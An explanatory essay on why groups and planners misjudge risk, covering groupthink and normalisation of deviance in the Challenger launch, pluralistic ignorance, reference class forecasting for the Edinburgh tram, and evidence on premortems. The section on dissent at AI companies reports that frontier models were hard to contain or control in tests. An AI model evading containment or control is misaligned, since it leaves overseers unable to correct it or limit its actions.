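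Defenders of Janis reply that students advising an imaginary factory have nothing to lose. Janis had written about people making decisions about war, and a McGraw Hill textbook cites the political scientist Alexander George, who thought Janis had not made it clear enough to readers that agreement-seeking arises under severe stress. Even Aldag and Fuller, among the theory's sharpest critics, agree that student groups are a poor test because they lack the continuing power relations of real groups. None of the experiments they reviewed used military planners, managers or politicians.

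The reply is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it does not explain why the role of cohesion was also weak in the historical cases, where the stakes were very high. It also narrows the theory. If groupthink occurs only in small groups under severe stress, it could explain a bad launch decision but not a belief that a whole profession holds for a decade. A cabinet in a crisis may fit Janis's description, but a research field has thousands of members who work for rival employers and have years to reconsider.

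Researchers have tested groupthink theory surprisingly little. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies, and *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that only a few of the theory's 24 variables had been adequately tested. Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory, while Aldag has concluded that it survives because it makes a good story.

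A smaller claim about leaders and procedures holds up. Groups consider less when a leader announces a preference early, and there is some evidence that they make worse decisions without a methodical way of comparing options. In one experiment, groups that had to reach unanimity made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority. These findings support some of Janis's practical advice, such as having leaders withhold their opinions at first, whether or not the rest of his causal chain is correct.

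### The Challenger launch as groupthink

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, which were made by a contractor, Morton Thiokol. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA managers objected that the data were inconclusive and asked for a reassessment, so Thiokol's team in Utah left the call to confer. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that senior managers there reversed the recommendation without seeking their engineers' agreement, and that one of them told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management one. The next morning a joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch,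 killing all seven people on board.

Much of this resembles Janis's list. The man with the two hats was Thiokol's head of engineering. According to the Online Ethics Center, his engineers had convinced him of the danger, but he changed his vote under pressure from NASA and his own management. The center also says that a NASA manager who took part did not report the engineers' concerns to other officials, which is what a mindguard does. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final decision did not know of the engineers' continuing opposition and probably would not have launched if they had known all the facts.

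In 1989 Esser and Lindoerfer took 88 statements from the commission's report on the Challenger accident that bore on some element of groupthink and coded each as evidence for or against it. Twice as many were for it as against, and the ratio rose during the last day before the launch. Aldag and Fuller object that the study had no comparison case, so an ordinary bad decision might score just as high. They add that any group will show more agreement as a decision approaches, and that none of the 88 statements concerned cohesion, which Janis thought essential. Cohesion would be surprising here, because the participants were at three sites in different states, and some worked for the customer and others for its contractor.

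### The Challenger launch as normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan first thought that NASA's managers had broken rules under pressure to launch. But when she examined the three most controversial violations that the commission had identified, she found "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules" (quoted by Aerossurance). Waiving a safety requirement, for example, looked reckless but was a formal procedure with its own paperwork. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan 2015, first published in 1996), she therefore looked for the cause in the preceding five years and found a process she named the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

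The designers had not expected the shuttle's O-rings to erode. When engineers found one that had lost 0.053 inches after the second flight, in 1981, they investigated, found a local cause and tested how much damage a seal could survive. In the laboratory, a ring still sealed after losing 0.095 inches, so they could now treat erosion below that figure as within limits. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint lost 0.171 inches and failed to seal. The engineers blamed a leak test that had used too little pressure. They raised the pressure, and the flights continued. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains, the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

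Each safe shuttle return was weak evidence that the joints were safe. Of the 23 earlier flights whose joints engineers could examine afterward, seven had damage in the type of joint that failed on Challenger. Even if each of those seven had carried a 10% chance of disaster, there would have been a 48% chance of all of them returning safely. Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, rejected the idea of a safety margin for erosion because erosion was a sign that the design was not working as intended.

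Several facts separate the two readings, most importantly timing. The groupthink reading places the error in a tense meeting on the evening before the launch, but engineers and managers had formally accepted seal damage in routine reviews for years. Those who accepted it included Thiokol engineers who later opposed the launch, so managers had not imposed the belief on silent experts. At the meeting, the engineers argued openly rather than censoring themselves, and NASA's managers rejected their argument partly because it fell short of the standard of evidence that both sides normally used. The engineers had linked seal damage to cold, but gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

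However, years of routine acceptance do not explain why Thiokol's managers left their engineers out of the final decision. Pressure from an important customer seems a more likely reason. Vaughan attributes the top officials' ignorance of the dispute to what she calls structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's divisions and reporting rules limit what each person knows. The official who did not pass on the concerns may have been following those rules or trying to avoid trouble, and the record would look the same either way. Vaughan better explains why nearly everyone thought that flying with damaged seals was acceptable, while social pressure helps explain the reversal on the last evening.

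Part of the error may need no social explanation. The engineers' charts compared the temperatures of flights that had leaks and left out the flights without damage. A plot of all 23 flights would have shown damage on all four with joints colder than 65°F and on only 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 1 in 250. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later used the same record in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* to estimate at least a 13% chance of catastrophic seal failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The higher figure extrapolates far below the temperature of any previous shuttle flight, but even a rough estimate would have strengthened the engineers' case.

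Vaughan developed her explanation from a single disaster, so the loss of Columbia in 2003 was a useful test of it. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the shuttle repeatedly, and investigators found that it had come loose on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem before a piece of foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing. Most of the people had changed since 1986, and there was no dramatic meeting on the eve of the launch. But Columbia, like the first case, was chosen because it ended in disaster. Every organisation that runs complex machines accepts some anomalies, and nobody has counted how often this does no harm.

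### Who doubts, and who says so

Engineers at NASA put the risk of losing a shuttle far higher than managers did. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had a general explanation for such gaps. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, he describes a "certainty trough", in which uncertainty is high among the people closest to the work and those furthest from it, and lower among those in between. The people who produced the missile accuracy figures knew how many assumptions had gone into them, so they were fairly uncertain. Managers and officers who relied on the figures and were committed to the missiles were much surer. Outsiders, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, were the least sure.

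People who build a system may know more than their managers about what could go wrong and still underestimate it, as even the shuttle's engineers apparently did. Lahsen (2005) interviewed climate scientists for *Seductive Simulations?* and found that people who built climate models were sometimes less critical of them than nearby colleagues who compared the models with observations. The builders had invested years in their models and could lose sight of the difference between the model and the atmosphere.

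Members of a group can also share doubts without knowing it. In pluralistic ignorance, a term from the early 1930s, most members privately disagree with what seems to be the general view, but each thinks they are alone and keeps quiet. Westphal and Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors of US companies and found that they underestimated how many fellow directors shared their concerns about strategy. The more directors underestimated this, the less they spoke up and the longer struggling companies kept to a failing plan.

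*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) measured this kind of misperception by asking researchers who work on language software for their own opinions and for a guess at their colleagues'. Only 17% agreed that more computing power and data, used with existing methods, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average they guessed that 47% would. The majority may have been wrong, since much of the field's later progress came from larger models. Revealing private doubts corrects people's beliefs about their colleagues, but it may not make their beliefs about the field more accurate.

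Career and funding incentives are a simpler explanation. A researcher whose grant depends on a method has reason to praise it, and a contractor has reason to please its customer. They may be misrepresenting their beliefs, but rewards can also change what people believe. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had students play the two sides of a lawsuit over $100,000 and predict what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs predicted more than defendants. The gap was about $18,500 when students knew their side before reading the evidence and about $7,000 when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side first had changed how they read the case. Sincere people can therefore make errors that follow their interests, and paying them to be accurate may not be enough to prevent it.

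Each explanation predicts a different pattern and calls for a different remedy:

| Explanation | What an observer should find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Doubts vanish from the meetings of one close group, especially after its leader takes a side | The leader speaks last; the group follows a set procedure and has someone argue against the plan |
| Normalisation of deviance | Limits widen step by step after harmless anomalies, and insiders sincerely agree with each step | Set the limits before the anomaly appears; bring in reviewers who have not grown used to it |
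| Certainty trough | Committed managers and users are surer than both the producers and the outsiders | Give decision-makers the producers' own estimates of uncertainty |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Anonymous answers show more doubt than public ones, and people misjudge their colleagues | Poll members anonymously and publish the result |
| Incentives | Errors follow the rewards and change when the rewards change | Change the rewards, or use forecasters with no stake |

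A remedy that doesn't match the cause of the error can fail completely. An anonymous poll of Thiokol's engineers on the evening before the launch would have shown strong opposition to it. The same poll in 1984 would probably have shown that most of them considered seal damage acceptable, and it might have made everyone more confident.

### Open dissent at AI companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of those two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. The models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders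 thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

People who sign an open letter are not censoring themselves, so groupthink describes them poorly. It could still affect smaller groups within the companies, including groups of critics. Pluralistic ignorance may have existed before the letter, and 1,100 signatures would help to end it, because each signatory learns how many others agree. Showing that it existed would require a survey, taken before the letter, of what employees believed and what they thought their colleagues believed.

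The certainty trough fits better, since many of the doubters work close to the models. It also predicts that their managers will be more confident, but the public record is mixed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could delay its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Executives may still be more confident than their staff that a particular model is safe, but public statements about the pace of development do not show whether they are.

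At least some employees clearly still find the models' behaviour alarming, so normalisation of deviance is not complete. That is only partly reassuring, because Thiokol's engineers also objected in the end, after years of accepting damaged seals. The companies' records would be better evidence, because they would show whether the companies relaxed their limits each time a model misbehaved without causing harm.

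Many AI employees own shares in their companies and would profit from successful releases. Dissenters therefore seem to be speaking against their financial interests, which makes their doubts less likely to be insincere. But expressing concern can earn colleagues' respect, and a slowdown could benefit companies that are already ahead.

None of this shows whether the doubters are right. The signatories chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample, and "many employees" could mean a small or a large share of the staff. Insiders' warnings also have a mixed record. Thiokol's engineers were right about the cold, but the NASA analysts who expected the Moon landings to fail were far too pessimistic. To find out who is better calibrated at the AI companies, the doubters and their managers would have to give probabilities for the same events, such as a released model causing a specified kind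 of harm within a year, and then compare their forecasts with what happens.

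## Optimism bias and forecasting from similar past projects

A forecaster can correct a team's forecast without finding out why it is wrong, by setting the team's reasoning aside and looking at how similar projects turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this in 1979 as a remedy for the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate the time or cost of a task even though they know that similar tasks overran. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* distinguishes between singular information, which concerns the task itself, such as how many parts it has, and distributional information, which is the record of how similar tasks went before. Planners who work from the details of the task take the "inside view", and those who start from the record take the "outside view".

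*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's own life. He was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall similar teams. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team ignored this outside view, which proved accurate, and carried on. They finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

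### Why people plan from the inside

In the first study in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), students writing a thesis predicted that they would finish in 33.9 days on average, but they took 55.5. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days, which was about a week too short.

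Other students thought aloud while predicting, and they talked mostly about their plans for the task and seldom about earlier tasks. They blamed past delays on temporary causes that they did not expect to recur. People who predicted how long somebody else would take relied more on past tasks and overestimated the time. Recalling earlier tasks removed the optimism only when Buehler and colleagues also had students connect those tasks with the one ahead.

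A rival explanation is that people do consider past tasks but remember them as shorter than they were. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* reports that correcting these memories is one of the few interventions that has made predictions more accurate. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions also reduces the error, while paying them to finish quickly increases it. A written record should help whether people ignore the past or misremember it.

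Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw their own estimates away. They proposed moving the estimate toward the average of similar cases:

corrected estimate = m + r · (e − m)

The corrected estimate is m + r(e − m), where m is the average outcome of similar projects, e is the team's own estimate, and r is the correlation between such estimates and outcomes in the past. Suppose similar projects took eight years on average, a team expects to take two, and r is 0.3. The corrected estimate is then 8 + 0.3 × (2 − 8) = 6.2 years. If past estimates were uncorrelated with outcomes, r is zero and the best forecast is the average.

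### From past overruns to a budget

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish professor who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a budgeting procedure, reference class forecasting:

1. Choose a class of finished projects similar to the planned one. It must be large enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out by what percentage each project exceeded its estimate, and arrange these overruns from smallest to largest.
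3. Decide what chance of overrunning the budget is acceptable.
4. Find the overrun that only that share of past projects exceeded, and add this percentage, the "uplift", to the new estimate.

The British Treasury told planners in 2003 to adjust for optimism using data from past projects. In 2004 the transport department published uplifts, percentages to add to cost estimates, that Flyvbjerg had calculated with the consultancy Cowi. Half of the 46 rail projects they studied had gone over their estimated cost by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. For the 172 road projects, the figures were 15% and 32%.

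Flyvbjerg traces the first practical use of the method to October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed plans for Line 2 of a tram network in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for about £320 million in total. Arup instead applied the uplifts for rail projects. Adding 40% gave £357 million, a budget with a 50% chance of being enough, and adding 57% gave £400 million, which had an 80% chance. Based on past rail projects, the promoter's budget was more likely than not to be too small.

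### How Edinburgh's planners avoided the correction

That forecast was never tested, because the city did not build Line 2 as a separate project. It built a line from the airport through the city centre, and a public inquiry later examined the budget. In 2005, the available funding exceeded the base estimate by 54%. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* describes how the planners classed the tram as "standard civil engineering", which required an uplift of 44% and kept the estimate within the available funding. The uplifts for rail (57%) and non-standard civil engineering (66%) would have raised it above the available funding. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) points out that the class the planners chose contained only three projects, all roads.

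The planners then cut the uplift to 24%, citing progress in managing 237 risks. By the final business case in 2007 they had dropped it altogether. They relied instead on a computer simulation that combined a list of possible problems, each with a guessed probability and cost. They concluded from it that an allowance of 15% had a 90% chance of being enough. But the simulation's accuracy depended on the guesses, which were made by people who believed in the project.

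The line opened in 2014, almost three years late and shorter than planned. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* puts its cost at about £836 million, against a budget of £545 million for the full line. If the planners had applied the 57% rail uplift to their 2007 base estimate of £449 million, they would have got £705 million. That is still less than the line cost, but £160 million more than the budget, so the shortfall would have been visible before the promoter signed the main construction contract in May 2008.

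Treasury rules let the planners reduce the uplift as their confidence in the cost estimate grew, and by 2006 the transport department required only 6% for rail schemes at the detailed design stage. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that 6% was too low and that such reductions brought optimism back into the estimates. He had co-written the 2004 guidance and was defending his own method, but the tram's cost supports him on this point.

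### What happened after Britain required the method

The main evidence that the method works comes from *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), a study of 107 large transport projects, 39 British and 68 American. The British projects, approved after 2003 and finished before 2019, exceeded their budgets by an average of 5% after adjusting for inflation. Park compared this with an average overrun of 38% for 50 earlier British projects, which the engineering firm Mott MacDonald reviewed for the Treasury in 2002.

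The before-and-after comparison is weak because the earlier group covered large public procurement of all kinds, while 35 of Park's 39 British projects were roads. Roads overrun less than most things governments build. In Flyvbjerg's international data, overruns averaged 20% for roads and 45% for rail, so a fair "before" figure for Park's sample may be closer to 20% than to 38%.

Bigger budgets could account for the rest of the drop. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) reports that 202 British road projects cost 20% more on average than their base estimates, which contained no allowance for risk. If planners had added the 15% uplift to those estimates, the average overrun would have been 1.20/1.15 − 1, or about 4%. Overruns on Park's British road projects averaged 4.7%. The uplift alone could therefore produce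 Park's result, even if roads became no cheaper and engineers no better at estimating.

A more realistic budget is still useful, because a government that knows the likely price can reject a project that isn't worth it. But a larger budget may also raise the price. Flyvbjerg quotes a construction saying that reserves get spent because they are there, and he recommends tight contracts and strict cost control alongside the uplifts.

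Park's comparison with the United States avoids the problem of the older sample. American planners simulated the risks they had listed, much as Edinburgh's planners did, instead of using reference class forecasting. Their budgets were supposed to have a 70% chance of being enough, but only 53% of them were. British budgets were supposed to have a 50% chance, and 62% were enough. The American shortfall is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Chance could explain the British surplus, since 39 projects with a true chance of 50% would do at least that well about one time in ten. This is the best evidence in the study because it compares stated probabilities with outcomes, and the British budgets were much better calibrated.

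Park's study does not show that the method caused the fall from 38% to 5%. The American projects overran by 7.7% on average, close to the British 5.3%. Park found a statistically significant difference only after raising the British budgets by about a tenth, to give them the same 70% target as the American ones. Park had chosen the United States because earlier research found no significant difference between British and American projects. If that research is right, either American overruns also fell steeply without the method, or the 38% is not comparable with the later figures. The study includes no earlier American projects, which would help to settle this.

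The 2004 guidance also recommended financial incentives to avoid overruns, better risk assessments and independent appraisals, so Park's comparisons cannot separate the effects of these measures from those of the uplifts. The sample leaves out cancelled projects, which may include some of the worst.

The averages hide very large errors in individual budgets. British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, and varied more than the American ones (standard deviation of 40 percentage points, compared with 27). An uplift raises every budget in a class by the same percentage, so it can remove the average error but doesn't help predict which projects will go wrong.

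The department's 2020 update recalculated the uplifts from many more projects, most of them outside Britain:

| Type of project | Overrun that half exceeded, 2004 | Same, 2020 | Overrun that a fifth exceeded, 2004 | Same, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 40% | 19% | 57% | 60% |
| Roads | 15% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 20% | 55% | 62% |

The median rail overrun halved when the class grew from 46 projects to 355, so a few dozen projects may be too few to give a stable uplift. The update nevertheless describes a class of 20 to 30 as robust. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues reviewed the work for the department in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (2021) and found it rigorous on the whole. But they asked for better support for the claim about class size, through a comparison of the method's predictions with actual costs since 2004. They could not check the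 calculations because the data were confidential.

De Reyck and colleagues also objected to using the median overrun as an uplift. Flyvbjerg had suggested it for governments that fund many projects and can offset overruns with savings elsewhere. But a few projects overrun so badly that the average overrun is well above the median. For rail, the average is 30% and the median is 19%. A government that added 19% to each of many equally large rail budgets would keep about half of the projects within budget but still overspend by about 9% in total.

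Large British rail projects have gone less well than Park's roads. Flyvbjerg writes in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) that planners also used the method for Crossrail, a railway under London whose cost he gives as £16 billion. It opened in 2022, more than three years late, and cost nearly £19 billion. For HS2, a high-speed line north from London, a blog post from the LSE (the London School of Economics) cites official figures from 2020 showing that the estimate for the main civil works had risen 85%, from £5.75 billion to £10.67 billion, when the highest official uplift for civil engineering was 66%. Both projects are well known partly because they went wrong, and a fifth of projects should exceed a budget that has an 80% chance of being enough. Still, Park's British sample includes only four projects that are not roads, so there is little evidence that the method has corrected rail budgets.

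### Whether bias, deception or changed plans cause overruns

Flyvbjerg's explanation of why projects overrun is disputed. In 2002, he and two colleagues published a study of 258 transport projects. About nine out of ten had cost more than estimated, and estimates had not improved over 70 years. The three argued that if poor data or models were the cause, some estimates would be too high and others too low, and the errors would shrink as engineers learned. Neither had happened, so they concluded that something was pushing the estimates down. Flyvbjerg names two causes, optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation. Cities have a reason to misrepresent costs because they compete for national funds, and one that publishes a realistic estimate may lose to a city with a lower estimate.

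But the selection effect described in the first section could produce the same pattern. If funders favour cheap proposals, most of the projects they choose will overrun even if every planner is honest and unbiased, and better models will not prevent this.

In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called Flyvbjerg's findings "fake news". His team had measured overruns from the budget when the decision to build was made. Costs usually rise between that decision and the signing of contracts, so they thought overruns should be measured from the contract price. They also said that the 258 projects were not representative. In their view, overruns come largely from scope changes and the complexity of construction, and can happen without planners being deluded or dishonest.

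Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right starting point for measuring an overrun depends on the question. It is the contract price when judging a contractor, and the earlier budget when judging whether the people who approved the project knew what it would cost. They agreed that the sample was probably unrepresentative but thought it made overruns look too small, because managers of bad projects are less likely to release their figures. They did not deny that scope changes and complexity add to costs, but argued that these problems occur in project after project, so planners who keep leaving them out of their estimates are showing bias.

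Flyvbjerg's starting point is better for studying overconfidence because decision-makers relied on that figure. The two sides are partly answering different questions about causes. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui explain where the extra money went, while Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain why nobody had budgeted for it. But if every unbudgeted cost counts as a sign of bias, no overrun could be evidence against Flyvbjerg's view.

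Part of the dispute can be tested. If costs rise because clients decide to build more, benefits should rise too. In the department's 2020 data, rail projects cost 30% more than their base estimates on average, and their benefits fell 25% short of the forecast. Roads cost 22% more, and their benefits fell 5% short. Not every project had data on both costs and benefits, but the extra spending does not seem to have produced more than planners had promised, and in Edinburgh it produced less track.

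The Edinburgh project also shows how hard it is to separate bias from deception. Its risk manager told the inquiry that the uplift for a non-standard project "would just compromise the deliverability of the system", which suggests a motive for choosing the lower figure. But he also said that the team believed in its approach because it had invested so much in understanding the risks, which sounds like sincere overconfidence. The inquiry had the impression that the promoter did not want to allow for optimism because doing so would raise the estimated cost.

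In 2006, Flyvbjerg rated the potential of forecasting from similar past projects as low where planners deliberately misrepresent costs, since they do not want an accurate forecast. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which he co-wrote, says instead that the method helps with both optimism bias and deliberate misrepresentation, because it replaces the planners' estimates with actual outcomes. Kahneman told Park that it can work against deception as long as an independent body does the checking. Park reads the British results as support for Kahneman's view, but had no measure of which estimates were deceptive.

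Kahneman's condition appears essential in light of the Edinburgh case, where the record of past projects was available but the promoter was free to choose the reference class and then reduce the uplift. Norway goes further and has outside experts review the cost estimates of its largest public projects.

### Projects without a close precedent

Edinburgh's planners could at least have compared their tram with other railways. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing past projects for comparison is harder when the technology itself is new, though he thinks most projects are new only to the people building them.

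In July 2023, OpenAI set itself a goal with no close precedent. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it announced that it aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, which meant finding ways to get AI systems much more capable than people to reliably do what people intend. OpenAI committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the work, and put its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike in charge. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI acknowledged that success was not guaranteed, but gave no probability.

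The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. *Fortune* reported that the team never received the fifth of computing power it was promised. The problem is still unsolved, with seven months left before the four-year deadline in July 2027.

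The company abandoned the original plan in the first year, so the end of the team does not show that four years was too short for the research. It is an example of what an inside view tends to miss, because a plan for solving a technical problem lists technical steps and rarely allows for the leaders resigning or the company using the computers for something else. The Israeli curriculum team had not allowed for giving up either, though 40% of similar teams had given up.

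Company research groups have existed for a long time, so this part of the forecast had precedents. Suppose half of such groups keep their leaders and budget for four years, and those that do have a 40% chance of solving their problem. The chance that a group does both is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The 50% could come from a record of past groups, even if the 40% is a guess.

A forecast from similar past projects depends heavily on which class of projects is used. One possible class is the deadlines that AI's founders set for their field in the 1950s and 1960s, all of which were missed. Another is large government programmes with a fixed goal, such as Apollo, which put people on the Moon by the end of the 1960s, as President Kennedy had promised. A common way to estimate the chance of success from a small sample is (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes among n past cases. A class with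 no successes in ten cases gives 8%, and one with five gives 50%. Critics and supporters could each pick a class that confirms what they already believe.

People outside the project can reduce this freedom by naming several classes before anyone looks up the outcomes, then reporting the forecast from each. If the forecasts differ as widely as 8% and 50%, the record does not justify much confidence in any one forecast. OpenAI's plan was also hard to forecast from past projects because it relied on AI systems to do much of the research. If they did, the record of human research teams would be a poor guide to how long the work would take.

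## Premortems and other exercises in imagining failure

OpenAI's superalignment team had no obvious class of past projects to compare itself with. A team in that position can instead try to imagine what might stop it from succeeding. The best-known way to do this is the premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, described the exercise in a 2003 book and then in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. The US National Weather Service (NWS) summarises his procedure in a handout, *The Pre-Mortem*:

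1. Team members learn the plan beforehand and set aside about an hour.
2. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has failed completely. The crystal ball does not show why.
3. Each person spends three minutes writing down every possible reason for the failure.
4. Members take turns reading out one reason each until the lists run out, and a facilitator writes them all on a board.
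5. The team deals with the two or three most serious problems and arranges another meeting about the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list to check whether any of the problems are emerging.

McDermott (2023) reports that by 2022 Klein had added a second round of writing, in which members note what they can personally do about the problems.

### Why assuming failure might help

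Klein's first argument is that people who worry about a plan usually still assume it will work, which limits the flaws they notice. Once the leader has declared the plan a failure, they no longer have to decide whether it could fail and can concentrate on explaining why it did.

The exercise may also make criticism safer. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* points out that a team is usually most harmonious when a project starts, so anyone who raises a problem then can seem disloyal. In a premortem, finding problems is the task, and the magazine's consultants have seen people compete to name the most worrying one. McDermott saw the usual silence at a class Klein taught in 2022, when Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke, and the silence turned out to be part of the lesson. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but explained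 them away.

Collins's *The premortem* retells a case from Klein's 2007 article. A military project was developing algorithms to help plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a previously silent member pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

Both arguments concern doubts that somebody in the room already has or could easily form, but a premortem cannot reveal a flaw that nobody present knows enough to imagine. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of companies that run US Department of Energy sites, therefore recommends inviting "wild cards", experienced people from outside the project. Its 2017 report, *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, also forbids talking while participants write, so that the most vocal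 members cannot steer the others.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

Advocates of premortems often claim that the exercise makes people 30% better at identifying risks. The number comes from a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins explains that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

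Klein's 2007 article described the result as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". The experiment does not support the word "correctly", because it showed only that people made longer lists, and longer lists are the weakest of the four kinds of evidence for a remedy. EFCOG cites the article for a rise of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

### Lower confidence in plans that nobody carried out

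Advocates' second most cited experiment measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. Collins reports that a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

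Nobody carried out the plan, so there is no way to tell whether the students' lower confidence was more accurate. The rebound in confidence matters because Klein's procedure also ends with repairs to the plan, so a team may finish a premortem with much of its confidence restored. Whether that confidence is justified depends on whether the repairs work.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested whether imagining failure affects confidence differently from imagining the future in general. They gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach, which required everyone to change their email password within five days. Some students imagined that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two, and the effect was large (about 0.8 standard deviations).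 In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals doing a premortem lost about the same amount of confidence, but a study of that size could easily miss a moderate difference.

The largest tests had people judge their own prospects. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer reported three preregistered online studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Depending on the study, they then imagined and explained a failure, a success or an outcome that could be either, or did no exercise. Those who imagined failure were less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success. Imagining success may account for part of that gap by raising confidence.

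Participants in the premortem groups also blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. Gandhi and colleagues consider this a self-serving bias and a harmful side effect. That seems right for health goals, since people who expect to fail through bad luck have little reason to change their habits. It is less clear for basketball, where wrong predictions are often due to bad luck. Planners also tend to omit outside causes from their forecasts, so thinking of more of them could make a forecast more accurate. However, participants who did a premortem were no more likely than the others to try to improve their results by, for example, doing research or changing a prediction.

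### Better objections and better results

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* provides a stronger test of the objections themselves, comparing premortems with ordinary brainstorming. Collins describes the version that Gallop and colleagues published in 2016. In that study, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six, and each team learned one of the two techniques. Every team received the same plan, to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

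A panel of senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique had produced them. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored above 70 on both scales, and the panel also preferred their changes to the plan. The plan came from a real project whose managers had missed some serious risks, and the premortem teams found more of those missed risks too.

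This is much better evidence than a count of reasons, because some of the risks had occurred. But the teams raised objections without forecasting how likely each risk was, so nobody could check whether they had become better calibrated or had only worried about more things. The experiment also used one plan and somewhere between 17 and 25 teams, so only about ten teams used each technique.

*Premortem light* (2016) reports a field experiment at Michigan Technological University in which 48 officer cadets completed six unfamiliar challenges in small teams. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, without taking longer overall.

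This is the only premortem experiment described here that showed an improvement in performance. But the cadets knew when they were using a new technique and may have tried harder. The experiment also did not test whether they had become better at predicting their own success. A team can make fewer errors and remain just as overconfident if its expectations rise along with its performance.

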